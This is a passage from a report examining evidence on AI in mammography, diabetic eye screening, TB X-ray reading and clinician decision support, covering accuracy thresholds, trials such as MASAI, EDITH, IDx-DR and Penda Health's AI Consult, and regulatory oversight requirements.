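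The same problem affects the higher sensitivity with AI in MASAI. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding a harmless tumour raises it. The next screening round should help to separate early detection from overdiagnosis. If AI found dangerous cancers early, there should be fewer left to find in that group, but if the extra cancers were harmless and would have stayed hidden, they will not be offset by fewer cancers later.

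### Dense breasts and ethnic groups

Dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram. MASAI found higher sensitivity with AI at every level of breast density, including extremely dense breasts. In PRAIM, detection rose by 19% for women with dense breasts and 17% for the others, though the increase for dense breasts fell just short of statistical significance. Recalls did not rise in either group. These results give little reason to limit AI to women with one type of breast tissue.

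Much less is known about how the software performs across ethnic groups. MASAI did not record ethnicity because Swedish clinics, for privacy reasons, do not routinely collect it. Up to 35% of the women in the target population had an immigrant background, so the trial probably included a varied group, but nobody can check whether the software missed more cancers in some ethnic groups than in others. A programme that introduces AI because of MASAI's results would have to record ethnicity itself to find out.

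### What screening authorities recommend

The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, in the version available in July 2026, suggest not replacing double reading with a single radiologist supported by AI, but suggest adding AI support to double reading. Both recommendations are conditional, and the guideline group rated the evidence for both as very low certainty. MASAI's arrangement falls between the two, since one radiologist read about 93% of scans and two read the rest.

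Italian medical societies have gone further, with non-binding guidelines that let AI decide which scans get one reader and which get two, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*. The guidelines advise against using AI as the second reader because the technology is not mature enough. Letting AI assign the readers keeps two human readers for the most suspicious scans and takes little more work than using AI as the second reader. MASAI's method needed only 15% more readings than having one radiologist read every scan. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that one reason for the Italian change was a shortage of doctors, which lengthens waiting times for mammograms.

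ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that staff shortages have led several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark to introduce AI. These decisions by individual programmes do not amount to a national policy of replacing a reader. The European Society of Breast Imaging remains cautious, and its *ESR Essentials* recommendations describe AI as an optional aid for radiologists.

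In Britain, the National Screening Committee advises on whether evidence justifies a change to screening. Its review, *Use of AI in breast cancer screening* (2021), found that the evidence was too limited and too poor in quality to recommend AI for classifying mammograms. Results from MASAI and PRAIM were published after that review. The committee later backed a prospective study of how staff would interact with AI and how AI would affect women's health, described in *UK NSC sponsors new research into use of AI in breast screening* (2023).

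### The UK's EDITH trial

EDITH is a randomised trial that plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 British screening centres. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), the trial's registration, describes three groups. The first has ordinary double reading. In the second, AI replaces the second reader and looks for cancers the first reader may have missed. In the third, AI reads first and assigns each scan to one or two experts, much as in MASAI, and scans with very high scores always go to arbitration. At least one expert reads every scan, so EDITH will not test letting AI clear scans without a human reader.

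The trial randomises whole clinic days, and each centre uses one AI product, chosen at random from those approved for the study. A later comparison will run the products on the same mammograms, which should help explain why some evaluations, such as the one in Derby, had worse results than others. Women learn about the trial with their screening invitation and can opt out. The EDITH study's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells them that AI may lead to more recalls.

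EDITH sets a stricter standard for detection than MASAI did for interval cancers. AI must find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than double reading, a difference chosen to match the Swedish result, and cause no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. A programme that mainly aims to save radiologists' time might accept equal detection, so the trial will also measure workload and cost.

Recruitment was due to run from May 2026 to November 2028. The first main analysis will cover detection and recalls but not interval cancers, so it won't show how many of the extra cancers, if any, were worth finding. The investigators will count interval cancers over three years, so complete figures can't be ready before late 2031. British women normally wait three years between screens, compared with up to two in Sweden, so a missed cancer has longer to grow before the next mammogram. The investigators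 also plan to report results by ethnicity, breast density, age and socioeconomic status.

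## Why may some eye and tuberculosis screening run without a specialist?

Every group in EDITH keeps at least one expert reading each mammogram, but some other screening no longer needs a specialist to read the images. Since 2018, the FDA has allowed software in American primary care clinics to diagnose diabetic eye disease without a doctor looking at the images. Since 2021, WHO has accepted software in place of human readers of chest X-rays for tuberculosis (TB).

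Four features make a screening task easier to hand over to software. The software answers one narrow question, so researchers can measure how often it is wrong. People who test positive get a further test before treatment, and that test catches most false alarms. There is usually time for a later test to find a missed case. Specialists are also so scarce that many people would otherwise not be tested.

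### The IDx-DR trial and its goals

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Treatment works best if doctors find the damage early, so people with diabetes should have regular eye examinations. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of American patients keep to the recommended schedule. The trial tested IDx-DR, which does the examination in the clinic where patients already go for their diabetes.

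In 2017 the investigators enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites. None had been diagnosed with retinopathy, and people with blurred vision or other lasting visual symptoms could not take part. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training, then took two pictures of each eye. The software checked the pictures' quality and reported whether the patient had "more than mild" retinopathy, the stage at which an eye specialist should take over. An expert photographer then took wider, stereoscopic pictures and a scan of the retina's layers. Specialist readers in Wisconsin graded these without knowing the software's result.

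To succeed, the trial had to show sensitivity above 75% and specificity above 77.5%. These thresholds are easy to confuse with the better-known figures of 85% and 82.5%, which the investigators used to calculate how many patients they needed. The investigators also call the higher figures "superiority endpoints", and *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a later study, describes them as cut-offs that the FDA mandated.

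Sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%). This is strong evidence that the software's true sensitivity is above 75%, but it could still be below 85%. Specificity was 90.7%, and its whole confidence interval was above both goals.

Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the goals to regulatory requirements, which they discussed with the FDA, and to the number of patients they expected to enrol. They do not base the goals on a judgment about how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. The goals also did not become a fixed standard. The current federal rule for this type of software, in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, requires makers to measure sensitivity and specificity under the expected conditions of use but sets no minimum for either. A competing product had goals of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, and Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists its results as 93.0%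 and 91.4%.

Other researchers have borrowed the IDx-DR goals for quite different tasks. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* cites the trial to support a benchmark of 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity for software that checks patients' messages for danger signs without a physician's help. This use of the trial is hard to justify, because a patient with chest pain cannot wait a year for another test, as a patient with early retinopathy usually can.

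### Patients without a usable image

The software could not give a result for everyone. The table shows the 852 patients whom the Wisconsin readers were able to grade.

| | Flagged | Cleared | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 10 |
| Mild or no retinopathy | 65 | 556 | 23 |

The published sensitivity leaves out the patients in the last column, who got no result from the software, so the real error rate depends partly on what the clinic does with them. If the clinic refers them all to an eye specialist, 183 of the 208 patients with the disease get a referral (88%), but specificity falls to 86% because 23 more people without the disease are referred too. If the clinic sends them home, only 173 of the 208 get a referral (83%).

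Another 40 patients had no usable grading from the readers. When Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results as if the software had been wrong about all 40, sensitivity fell to 80.7%. The lower end of its confidence interval, 76.7%, still met the 75% goal.

The software flagged every patient at the more advanced stages of retinopathy, so nearly all of the 25 patients it missed were at the earliest stage that counted as more than mild. It did less well on swelling at the centre of the retina, which can threaten sight. It flagged 16 of the 19 patients whose layer scan showed such swelling.

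### What the FDA allowed

The FDA's reasons, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, closely match the four features. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so repeat screening gives further chances to find a missed case. A false alarm leads to an examination by an eye care professional, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway. The agency therefore saw little added risk from either error, provided that clinics follow the conditions on use:

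- The patient must be an adult with diabetes who has never had a diagnosis of retinopathy.
- The clinic must use one named model of camera, and the maker must provide a training programme.
- Patients with a positive result need an immediate referral.
- Patients with no result need an immediate retest or a referral.
- Patients with a negative result should test again later. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018) gives the interval as 12 months.

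A physician still passes on the result and explains the referral, but does not interpret the pictures.

The label also warns that the software detects no other disease. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. It was not designed to look for glaucoma, but an eye doctor might have noticed the enlarged cup. A patient who takes a negative result to mean that both eyes are healthy could be worse off than one who knows an eye examination is overdue.

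### Results after the trial, and who is liable

Accuracy had already dropped once before the FDA's decision, when the software moved from laboratory images to clinics. An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% on the laboratory images, about ten points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons. Novices took the clinic pictures, so their quality was lower. The Wisconsin readers saw more than twice as much of the retina as the software did. The trial also enrolled patients as they came, which left less scope for selection.

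Cloudy lenses are a particular problem. Among the patients without a full set of results, 48% had a cloudy lens or one that readers could not grade, compared with 10% of the others. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, which compared the software with ophthalmologists' examinations, found the same weakness in ordinary use. For severe retinopathy, sensitivity was 94.4% and specificity 90.5% when the researchers excluded patients without an analysable image, but both figures fell when they included those patients.

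A change of camera also calls for new evidence. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 trial of a new version of the software with a cheaper handheld camera. This camera takes one lower-contrast picture per eye and covers less of the retina, so the maker could not assume that the 2018 results still applied.

The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the software's performance. *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary that presents the company's position, says AMA policy requires makers of autonomous AI to do so. The AMA's 2026 call for physician oversight is hard to reconcile with an autonomous product. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls the liability arrangement innovative but exceptional, and reports the maker's figure of more than 1,000 clinics using the system.

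It makes sense for the maker to accept liability if the clinic's doctor cannot check the result. Liability also gives the maker a financial reason to keep the software within its tested use. It helps a patient less if the missed disease is discovered years later, because by then it may be hard to prove that the damage was visible in the original image.

### Software in place of the X-ray reader

An estimated 2.6 million people who developed TB in 2023 went undetected. About half of the people with confirmed TB in national surveys report no symptoms, so health workers cannot rely on coughs and fevers to find them. Chest X-rays can reveal many of these cases, but much of the world has too few people trained to read them.

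In 2021 WHO conditionally recommended that software "may be used in place of human readers" in screening people aged 15 and over for TB. The recommendation also covers triage, where staff decide which patients seeking care need a TB test. WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

According to WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*, its expert panel based that view on three independent evaluations of three commercial products. The evaluators set each product's operating threshold to reach 90% sensitivity, then compared its specificity with that of human readers in the same study. Results for both software and human readers varied considerably between settings, and the panel could not combine them into one estimate. But the two ranges overlapped so much that the panel saw little difference between them. It added that the human readers in the studies may have been more skilled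 than the general practitioners who read X-rays in many clinics, in which case the comparison understated how well the software would perform relative to those practitioners.

Screening still needs trained staff when software replaces the person who reads the X-rays. A draft WHO specification (2024) assumes that trained radiographers will take the X-rays and judge their quality. It calls for makers to compare their software with at least three radiologists, and recommends more than 15,350 participants for a study that enrols people as they come for screening. At the assumed prevalence of 2%, only about 307 of them would have TB.

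In June 2025 WHO approved six software products for detecting TB after a new independent evaluation. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a patient organisation's copy of the notice, repeats that people who screen positive need a confirmatory test before treatment. It also says that WHO does not yet recommend the software for children under 15, and a guideline from WHO (2025) keeps the same age limit. One difficulty in evaluating the software for children is that doctors often cannot confirm TB in a child with a laboratory test, so researchers lack a firm diagnosis to check the software's results against.

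### WHO's targets for a screening test

WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) sets accuracy targets for developers, whether their tests use X-rays, blood or breath. A modelling team derived the targets from two aims: screening and diagnosis together should find at least 60% of the TB cases in the population, and about 5% of the people sent for a diagnostic test should have TB. If the share with TB were much lower, the diagnostic test would be used in a healthier group than the one in which researchers evaluated it, and its positive results would be less reliable.

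The modelling produced three types of test. The last two columns show how the minimum version would perform in a population where 1% have TB.

| Type of test | Minimum sensitivity / specificity | Optimal sensitivity / specificity | Sent for diagnosis, per 1,000 screened | Share of TB cases diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate enough to use alone | 90% / 80% | 95% / 95% | 200 | 80% |
| Sensitive, with a second screening test | 90% / 60% | 95% / 85% | 125 | 60% |
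| Specific, for places with little health care | 60% / 98% | 70% / 98% | 25 | 50% |

The share diagnosed is lower than the sensitivity because the diagnostic test also misses some cases. The first type would raise about 22 false alarms for every true case it flagged. That many would be hard to defend if each led to a biopsy, but the usual next step is a laboratory test on a sputum sample.

The third type misses four cases in ten and falls short of WHO's 60% aim. WHO accepts it only if it is cheap, easy to use and can reach people existing tools do not. These people would otherwise not be screened, so finding half of the cases is a large gain.

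### How a programme sets its threshold

Each programme chooses the threshold at which its TB software sends people for a confirmatory test. A threshold that works in one country may miss too many cases in another, partly because the software performs differently in different populations. WHO's panel also expected screening to find disease at an earlier stage than triage does, so the two uses could need different thresholds even in the same district.

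Stop TB Partnership's *Implementation Guide of Computer Aided Detection (CAD) Technology with Ultraportable X-ray Devices* therefore describes how to adjust the threshold in stages. A programme can start with a provisional score, check how many of the people flagged have TB, and move the threshold as results come in. The programme also has to give the confirmatory test to some people with low scores to learn about missed cases.

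Suppose a programme X-rays 10,000 people, of whom 100 have TB. The scores and accuracy figures are invented, except for the accuracy in the middle row, which is WHO's minimum for a test used alone.

| Threshold score | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | Confirmatory tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 90% | 20 | 1,070 |
| 40 | 90% | 80% | 10 | 2,070 |
| 20 | 95% | 60% | 5 | 4,055 |

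Lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 finds ten more people with TB but requires 1,000 extra tests, or 100 for each additional person found. Lowering it again to 20 finds five more, with almost 400 extra tests for each.

The lowest threshold misses the fewest TB cases among the people screened, but may not find the most cases overall. With 4,055 tests, the programme could keep the threshold at 40 and screen about 19,600 people, flagging 176 people with TB instead of 95. This works only if the programme has the staff and equipment to X-ray that many people. If it has plenty of tests but only one X-ray van, it should choose a lower threshold.

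Cheaper confirmatory tests could also let programmes flag more people. HIFA's *WHO recommends new diagnostic tools to help end TB* (2026), a health forum's copy of a WHO announcement, describes tests that staff can run near the patient and testing with tongue swabs. These tools could have that effect if they make confirmation easier.

### Do people who test positive reach care?

A positive result is useful only if the patient gets the next test and then treatment. The IDx-DR trial measured accuracy and did not show how many flagged patients later saw an eye specialist. If 60% did, only 52% of people with the disease would reach a specialist at a sensitivity of 87%. Patients who skip their yearly eye examination because of cost, distance or time may well skip the referral for the same reasons.

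Testing on the spot clearly helps with the first step, getting patients screened. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes ACCESS, a randomised trial in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed eye screening to 100%. The same review notes a drawback of removing the clinician, which is that nobody continually feeds corrections back to the system. A clinic could get some of this feedback by asking eye specialists what they found in the patients it referred, but this would not reveal the cases the system missed.

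*Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) concludes that the value of AI-based TB screening programmes depends on the threshold, the clinic's workflow and the capacity for confirmatory testing, as well as on accuracy. If a programme flags 2,070 people but can test only 500, its effective sensitivity is much lower than the software's.

Patients may also have no way to question a result. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, examine TB screening in Tanzania and eye and TB screening in Zambia. They argue that patients are not told that software read their images or how often it is wrong, and cannot ask for a person to check. They infer this largely from published studies and deployment documents, which describe no such arrangements, so some clinics may do better than they suggest. But the problem is serious for someone with a cough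 and a negative result, who has good reason to want a second opinion. Brown and Yamoah want every programme to tell patients about the software and offer a human override. Sending only disputed X-rays to remote specialists would require far fewer of them than having specialists read every X-ray.

### Why mammography is different

| | Diabetic eye disease | Tuberculosis | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
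| Narrow question | Yes, but other eye diseases go unnoticed | Yes, but other lung diseases go unnoticed | Yes |
| Confirmatory step | Eye examination | Laboratory test | More imaging, sometimes a biopsy |
| Time to catch a miss | Usually, with a retest in a year | Often not | Uncertain, with two or three years between screens |
| Too few specialists | Many patients go unexamined | Often nobody to read the X-ray | A shortage, but programmes still have readers |

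Diabetic eye disease meets all four conditions reasonably well. Tuberculosis does not meet the third, since a person whose infection the software misses can become gravely ill and infect others, and the screening van may not return for years. The case for screening for tuberculosis without a specialist depends mostly on the shortage of people to read X-rays, so it is weaker in a city hospital with a radiologist on duty, even though WHO's recommendation also covers such hospitals.

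Mammography also addresses a narrow question and has a confirmatory step, although that step is more invasive. The main difference is that radiologists in European programmes already read every scan, so if software cleared scans without them, some women could miss a diagnosis they would otherwise have received. The MASAI trial cannot show how often that would happen, because a radiologist still read every scan.

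The same reasoning applies to eye screening in countries that already do it well. England has a national screening programme for people with diabetes, and another product, EyeArt, detected 95.7% of referable retinopathy in 30,405 of the programme's screening episodes. EyeArt should be compared with the programme's own graders there, whereas patients at an American clinic may otherwise get no eye examination at all.

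## What is asked of AI used by nurses, clinical officers and doctors?

Software that reads images without a specialist has to be accurate enough on its own. When a health worker gets the output as advice, a wrong suggestion harms the patient only if the worker follows it. The accuracy required therefore depends on how well the worker can judge the advice and what the worker would have done without it.

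### How the user's training changes the standard

A cardiologist can discard a poor suggestion about a heart patient in seconds. A generalist may recognise bad advice about a common illness but not about a rare one. A community health worker with basic training may not know enough to disagree with the output, and may have to follow it or ignore it altogether.

The least trained users may need the most reliable software, because they may follow more of its harmful advice. Suppose, using invented figures, that a program gives harmful advice for 5% of patients. If a specialist follows one in ten of these suggestions, a generalist half and a community health worker nine in ten, the harmful advice affects 0.5%, 2.5% and 4.5% of their patients. To keep the figure at 0.5% for everyone, the program could give harmful advice for 5% of the specialist's patients, but only 1% of the generalist's and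 about 0.6% of the community health worker's.

Those users also have the most to gain, because they make more mistakes without AI. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. Clinical officers see patients on their own after three years of training and a year's internship. This one credits an AI tool that double-checks her work with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. A cardiologist would hardly have needed that help, but the officer says that on any other day the child would have gone home.

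Software for health workers with less training can therefore improve on usual care more easily, but it is harder to use safely. A tool for specialists has to find things they miss, while a tool for community health workers has to give advice that is safe to follow without much checking. The need for safe advice favours narrow questions and early referral.

### A model of nurses' reliance on AI

Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, puts similar reasoning into a formula:

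predicted error = reliance × (1 − accuracy)

Accuracy is the share of the AI's recommendations that are right, and reliance is the share that the nurse follows. If the AI is right 70% of the time and the nurse follows it 88% of the time, the predicted error rate is 0.88 × 0.30, or about 26%. In the model, reliance rises with the AI's accuracy and the difficulty of the task, and falls with the nurse's experience. Tajima then works out how accurate the AI must be to keep errors below a target:

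| Nurse and task | Accuracy needed for errors below 10% | Accuracy needed for errors below 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No experience, simple task | 85% | 67% |
| No experience, complex task | 89% | 78% |
| Ten years' experience, simple task | 81% | 54% |
| Ten years' experience, complex task | 88% | 74% |

The model is based on nine average results from three experiments unrelated to nursing, in which 3,502 online workers used AI to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. Reliance rose by only about two percentage points for every ten points of accuracy. Tajima chose values for the effects of experience and difficulty on theoretical grounds because the experiments did not provide them. On complex tasks, ten years' experience lowers the required accuracy by only one point for the 10% target and four for the 20% target, but this reflects the chosen values and is not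 evidence that experience matters so little. Tajima calls the thresholds illustrative.

The basic formula also assumes that nurses who overrule the AI are always right. In a fuller version that allows for their mistakes, if inexperienced nurses are right only 60% of the time by themselves, the AI accuracy needed to keep errors below 10% on complex tasks rises from 89% to 92%. Experienced nurses overrule the AI more often on simple tasks, so their own mistakes add more to the error rate. If they are right 70% of the time or less, even a perfect AI cannot keep errors below 10%.

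The ability to spot bad advice has a much larger effect. If inexperienced nurses caught half the wrong recommendations they would otherwise follow, the accuracy needed for the 20% target on complex tasks would fall from 78% to 52%. The speed-dating experiments can't show how many of these recommendations nurses would catch.

The targets also don't account for what happens without AI. A nurse who is right 60% of the time when working alone makes mistakes in 40% of cases. The fuller version of the model predicts that the same nurse, using an AI that is right 70% of the time, would make mistakes in about 31% of complex cases. The AI would prevent more than a fifth of the nurse's mistakes even though it fails both targets in the table. Tajima puts the accuracy of general language models on complex clinical tasks at roughly 50% to 70%, but that range comes from papers published in 2024 and is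 a poor guide to current models.

### Why false alerts weaken true ones

The FDA's decision-support exemption excludes time-critical software because users have less time to check its output than they would with routine advice. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert, for example, may have only minutes to respond. Staff can act on such alerts without a lengthy check only if most of them deserve a response. When too many are false, staff start to ignore them all, which is called alert fatigue.

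In another invented example, 20 of 1,000 hospital patients develop sepsis. At a low operating threshold, the software flags 18 of the 20 and raises 98 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in six is true. If staff come to ignore half of all alerts, they respond to only nine patients with sepsis. At a higher threshold, the software flags 15 of the 20 and raises 20 false alarms. If staff respond to 90% of these alerts, they reach 13 or 14 patients with sepsis. The less sensitive setting helps more people in this example, so a hospital needs to measure how many true alerts lead to action as well as how many the software produces.

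*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, dealt with this problem when it built AI Consult. The tool sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI, at several points during the visit. It then shows a green tick, a yellow bell that the clinician may open, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge. In early tests, gaps in the patient's history triggered too many red pop-ups. Penda made the tool more lenient about history but kept the red pop-up for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse.

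Timing mattered even for routine advice. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. Penda moved the check earlier and cut the average response time to under three seconds.

Clinicians may also ignore good alerts. Penda's reviewers considered the tool's red alerts generally sound, but in the first month clinicians with the tool left them unresolved almost as often as colleagues for whom it ran invisibly. After Penda coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers, the share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but stayed at about 40% among the others. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool produced several red alerts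 recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Alerts were not reliably visible at the time, and the investigators could not tell whether the clinician had seen these.

### Fewer errors at Penda Health

The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinical officers in each clinic access to AI Consult. After some officers left the company, 57 had the tool and 49 did not. The main results cover visits from March onward, after staff had a month to get used to the tool.

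A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment separately on a scale of 1 to 5, with 1 or 2 counting as an error. The error rates below are approximate, calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

| Type of error | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
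|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

These are useful improvements, but about half of the treatment plans still contained an error. Physicians found treatment errors even in 34% of the visits that ended with a green tick for treatment, compared with 68% of those that ended with a red alert.

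OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. Blinding the raters reduces the risk of bias, but they still saw only the notes. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error.

When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered. Their reports may also poorly reflect the quality of treatment, because patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%).

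### The later randomised trial

A larger study of patients' health followed at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports on 9,691 patients whose clinical officers worked either with or without AI Consult. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

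Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics; one clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one remains possible.

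Expert reviewers again preferred the AI group's notes, including the diagnoses and treatment plans. This fits the main result if most errors reviewers find do not make patients worse within two weeks. In the earlier study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of visits, while in the trial only about one patient in fifty had a treatment failure. Many of the patients had infections, some of which would have cleared up anyway. The errors may still harm patients later, as untreated high blood pressure does, or harm other people, as needless antibiotics do. However, the trial found no improvement in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or the correct use of antibiotics for fever.

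An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their choice justified in only 28% of cases. Penda offered no extra incentives to use the tool during the trial, so these figures probably reflect ordinary use better than those from the earlier coaching period. Better use of the alerts might have produced a larger benefit, but the trial can't show how much larger.

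No serious adverse event was linked to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. They estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

### A second doctor in the room

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 community health extension workers at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. These workers have a three-year diploma that focuses on outreach and basic care. The workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, and could revise it after reading a language model's feedback. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, so the evaluation did not rely on notes alone. The physician later compared the two versions of the plan without being told which was which. The AI's advice did not affect the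 patients' care.

After receiving the AI's feedback, the workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of visits they said it had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found some error in 64% of the original plans and judged the revised plans almost no better. Missing medicines became slightly less common, while the number of tests unlikely to be useful rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. The workers also ordered more tests for anaemia and urinary infections without detecting significantly more cases.

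The workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but they were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. This is direct evidence that less trained users may not filter advice well, and it supports holding their software to a higher standard than software for specialists.

Academic physicians who reviewed the written plans for 59 of these patients judged that the AI reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same patients put the reduction at 4 points, which could be due to chance. The gap seems to come mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians on site may have known which patients were unlikely to keep to a stricter treatment. Either way, reviews of notes, like those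 at Penda, may overstate how much care has improved.

### What to test before use

Many evaluations test the software alone or on written cases. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda and compared answers from five language models with those of local clinicians. In the randomised trial reported in *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands worked through written cases with or without GPT-4o, and the AI improved their performance. Such studies can rule out weak software cheaply. But a written case already contains the relevant facts, while a health worker has to notice them and then decide which advice to accept. A health service therefore also needs a trial in which the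 intended users work with the software on patients like its own. Ideally, someone else would examine some of those patients independently, as in Kano.

Before that, the service can run the software silently on its own patients and have clinicians review the output. The result can depend on who the reviewers are. Penda's quality team checked 100 cases from the first version of AI Consult and found no harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a physician panel found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of 1,469 records from July to September 2024, before the second version came out. At that rate, the chance of finding none in Penda's 100 cases would have been well below one in a thousand. The panel may have applied stricter criteria, or the tool may have changed between the two reviews. A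 maker's or clinic's own audit is therefore a weak substitute for an outside one.

Local testing also reveals advice that would be reasonable elsewhere but does not suit the local clinic. AI Consult at first recommended tests that Penda's clinics did not have, and some clinicians wanted it to follow Kenyan guidelines more closely on conditions such as meningitis and heart attack. One complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. In the physician panel's review, most fabricated statements involved misreadings of abbreviations or drug names, which can vary from place to place.

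AI tools need monitoring after approval, because both the software and its users change. During the first Penda study, managers could see the notes, the alerts and the clinicians' responses, and staff reported any harm to patients. A rise in unresolved red alerts could mean that the system has become slow, that its advice has got worse or that staff have stopped reading the advice. The service should also repeat its tests when the maker replaces the underlying model. The randomised trial used a May 2025 release of GPT-4o. Newer models may perform better but could make different mistakes.

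### Do scarce staff justify a lower bar?

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Software below a specialist's standard could still improve care in places with so few doctors, as with X-rays in a district without a radiologist. It can also be cheap. In the Penda trial, the language model cost about 4 US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, though the 4 cents excluded the cost of building and running the system.

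The objection is that a shortage of staff also leaves fewer people to catch the software's mistakes. The workers in Kano could barely tell helpful advice from unhelpful, and rushed clinicians have less time to judge it. In the first Penda study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. Over Penda's roughly 1,000 daily visits, the difference would add up to more than 50 hours of clinicians' time a day. The later trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time may not be inevitable. Regulators are scarce too, and Brown and Yamoah report that no African country had implemented formal AI regulation by 2024.

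As with patients who have no doctor nearby, the shortage is a better reason to accept missed problems than to accept harmful advice, which can leave patients worse off than without the software. In the physician panel's review of the first AI Consult, 67 harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes, while clinicians fully removed a risk from their original notes in 118 visits. If the harms were equally serious, the tool did more good than harm, but it did slightly more harm than good (134 against 118) if harm from the software counts double.

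A clinic with few staff could therefore reasonably use a tool that finds only some mistakes, provided the tool's advice is rarely dangerous and workers can refer patients or call a doctor when unsure. The clinics in these studies had more support than many public clinics. Penda regularly audits its clinicians' work, and the community clinic in Kano can reach a physician by video or telephone at any time. Neither study shows that the same software would be safe for a health worker who cannot call anyone for help.

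## When must a clinician check the AI, and how often does the check catch errors?

The law seldom requires a clinician to approve every output of a medical AI. European law requires that competent people be able to oversee the system, and some American states require or reward review for particular uses. None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch. In experiments, the share reviewers caught ranged from about a fifth to most of the errors.

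### What the EU AI Act asks of makers and hospitals

The AI Act divides the work of oversight between the maker and the "deployer", which in medicine usually means the hospital, clinic or screening programme that uses the system. The maker's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the amendments of July 2026. A high-risk system must enable the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

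- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
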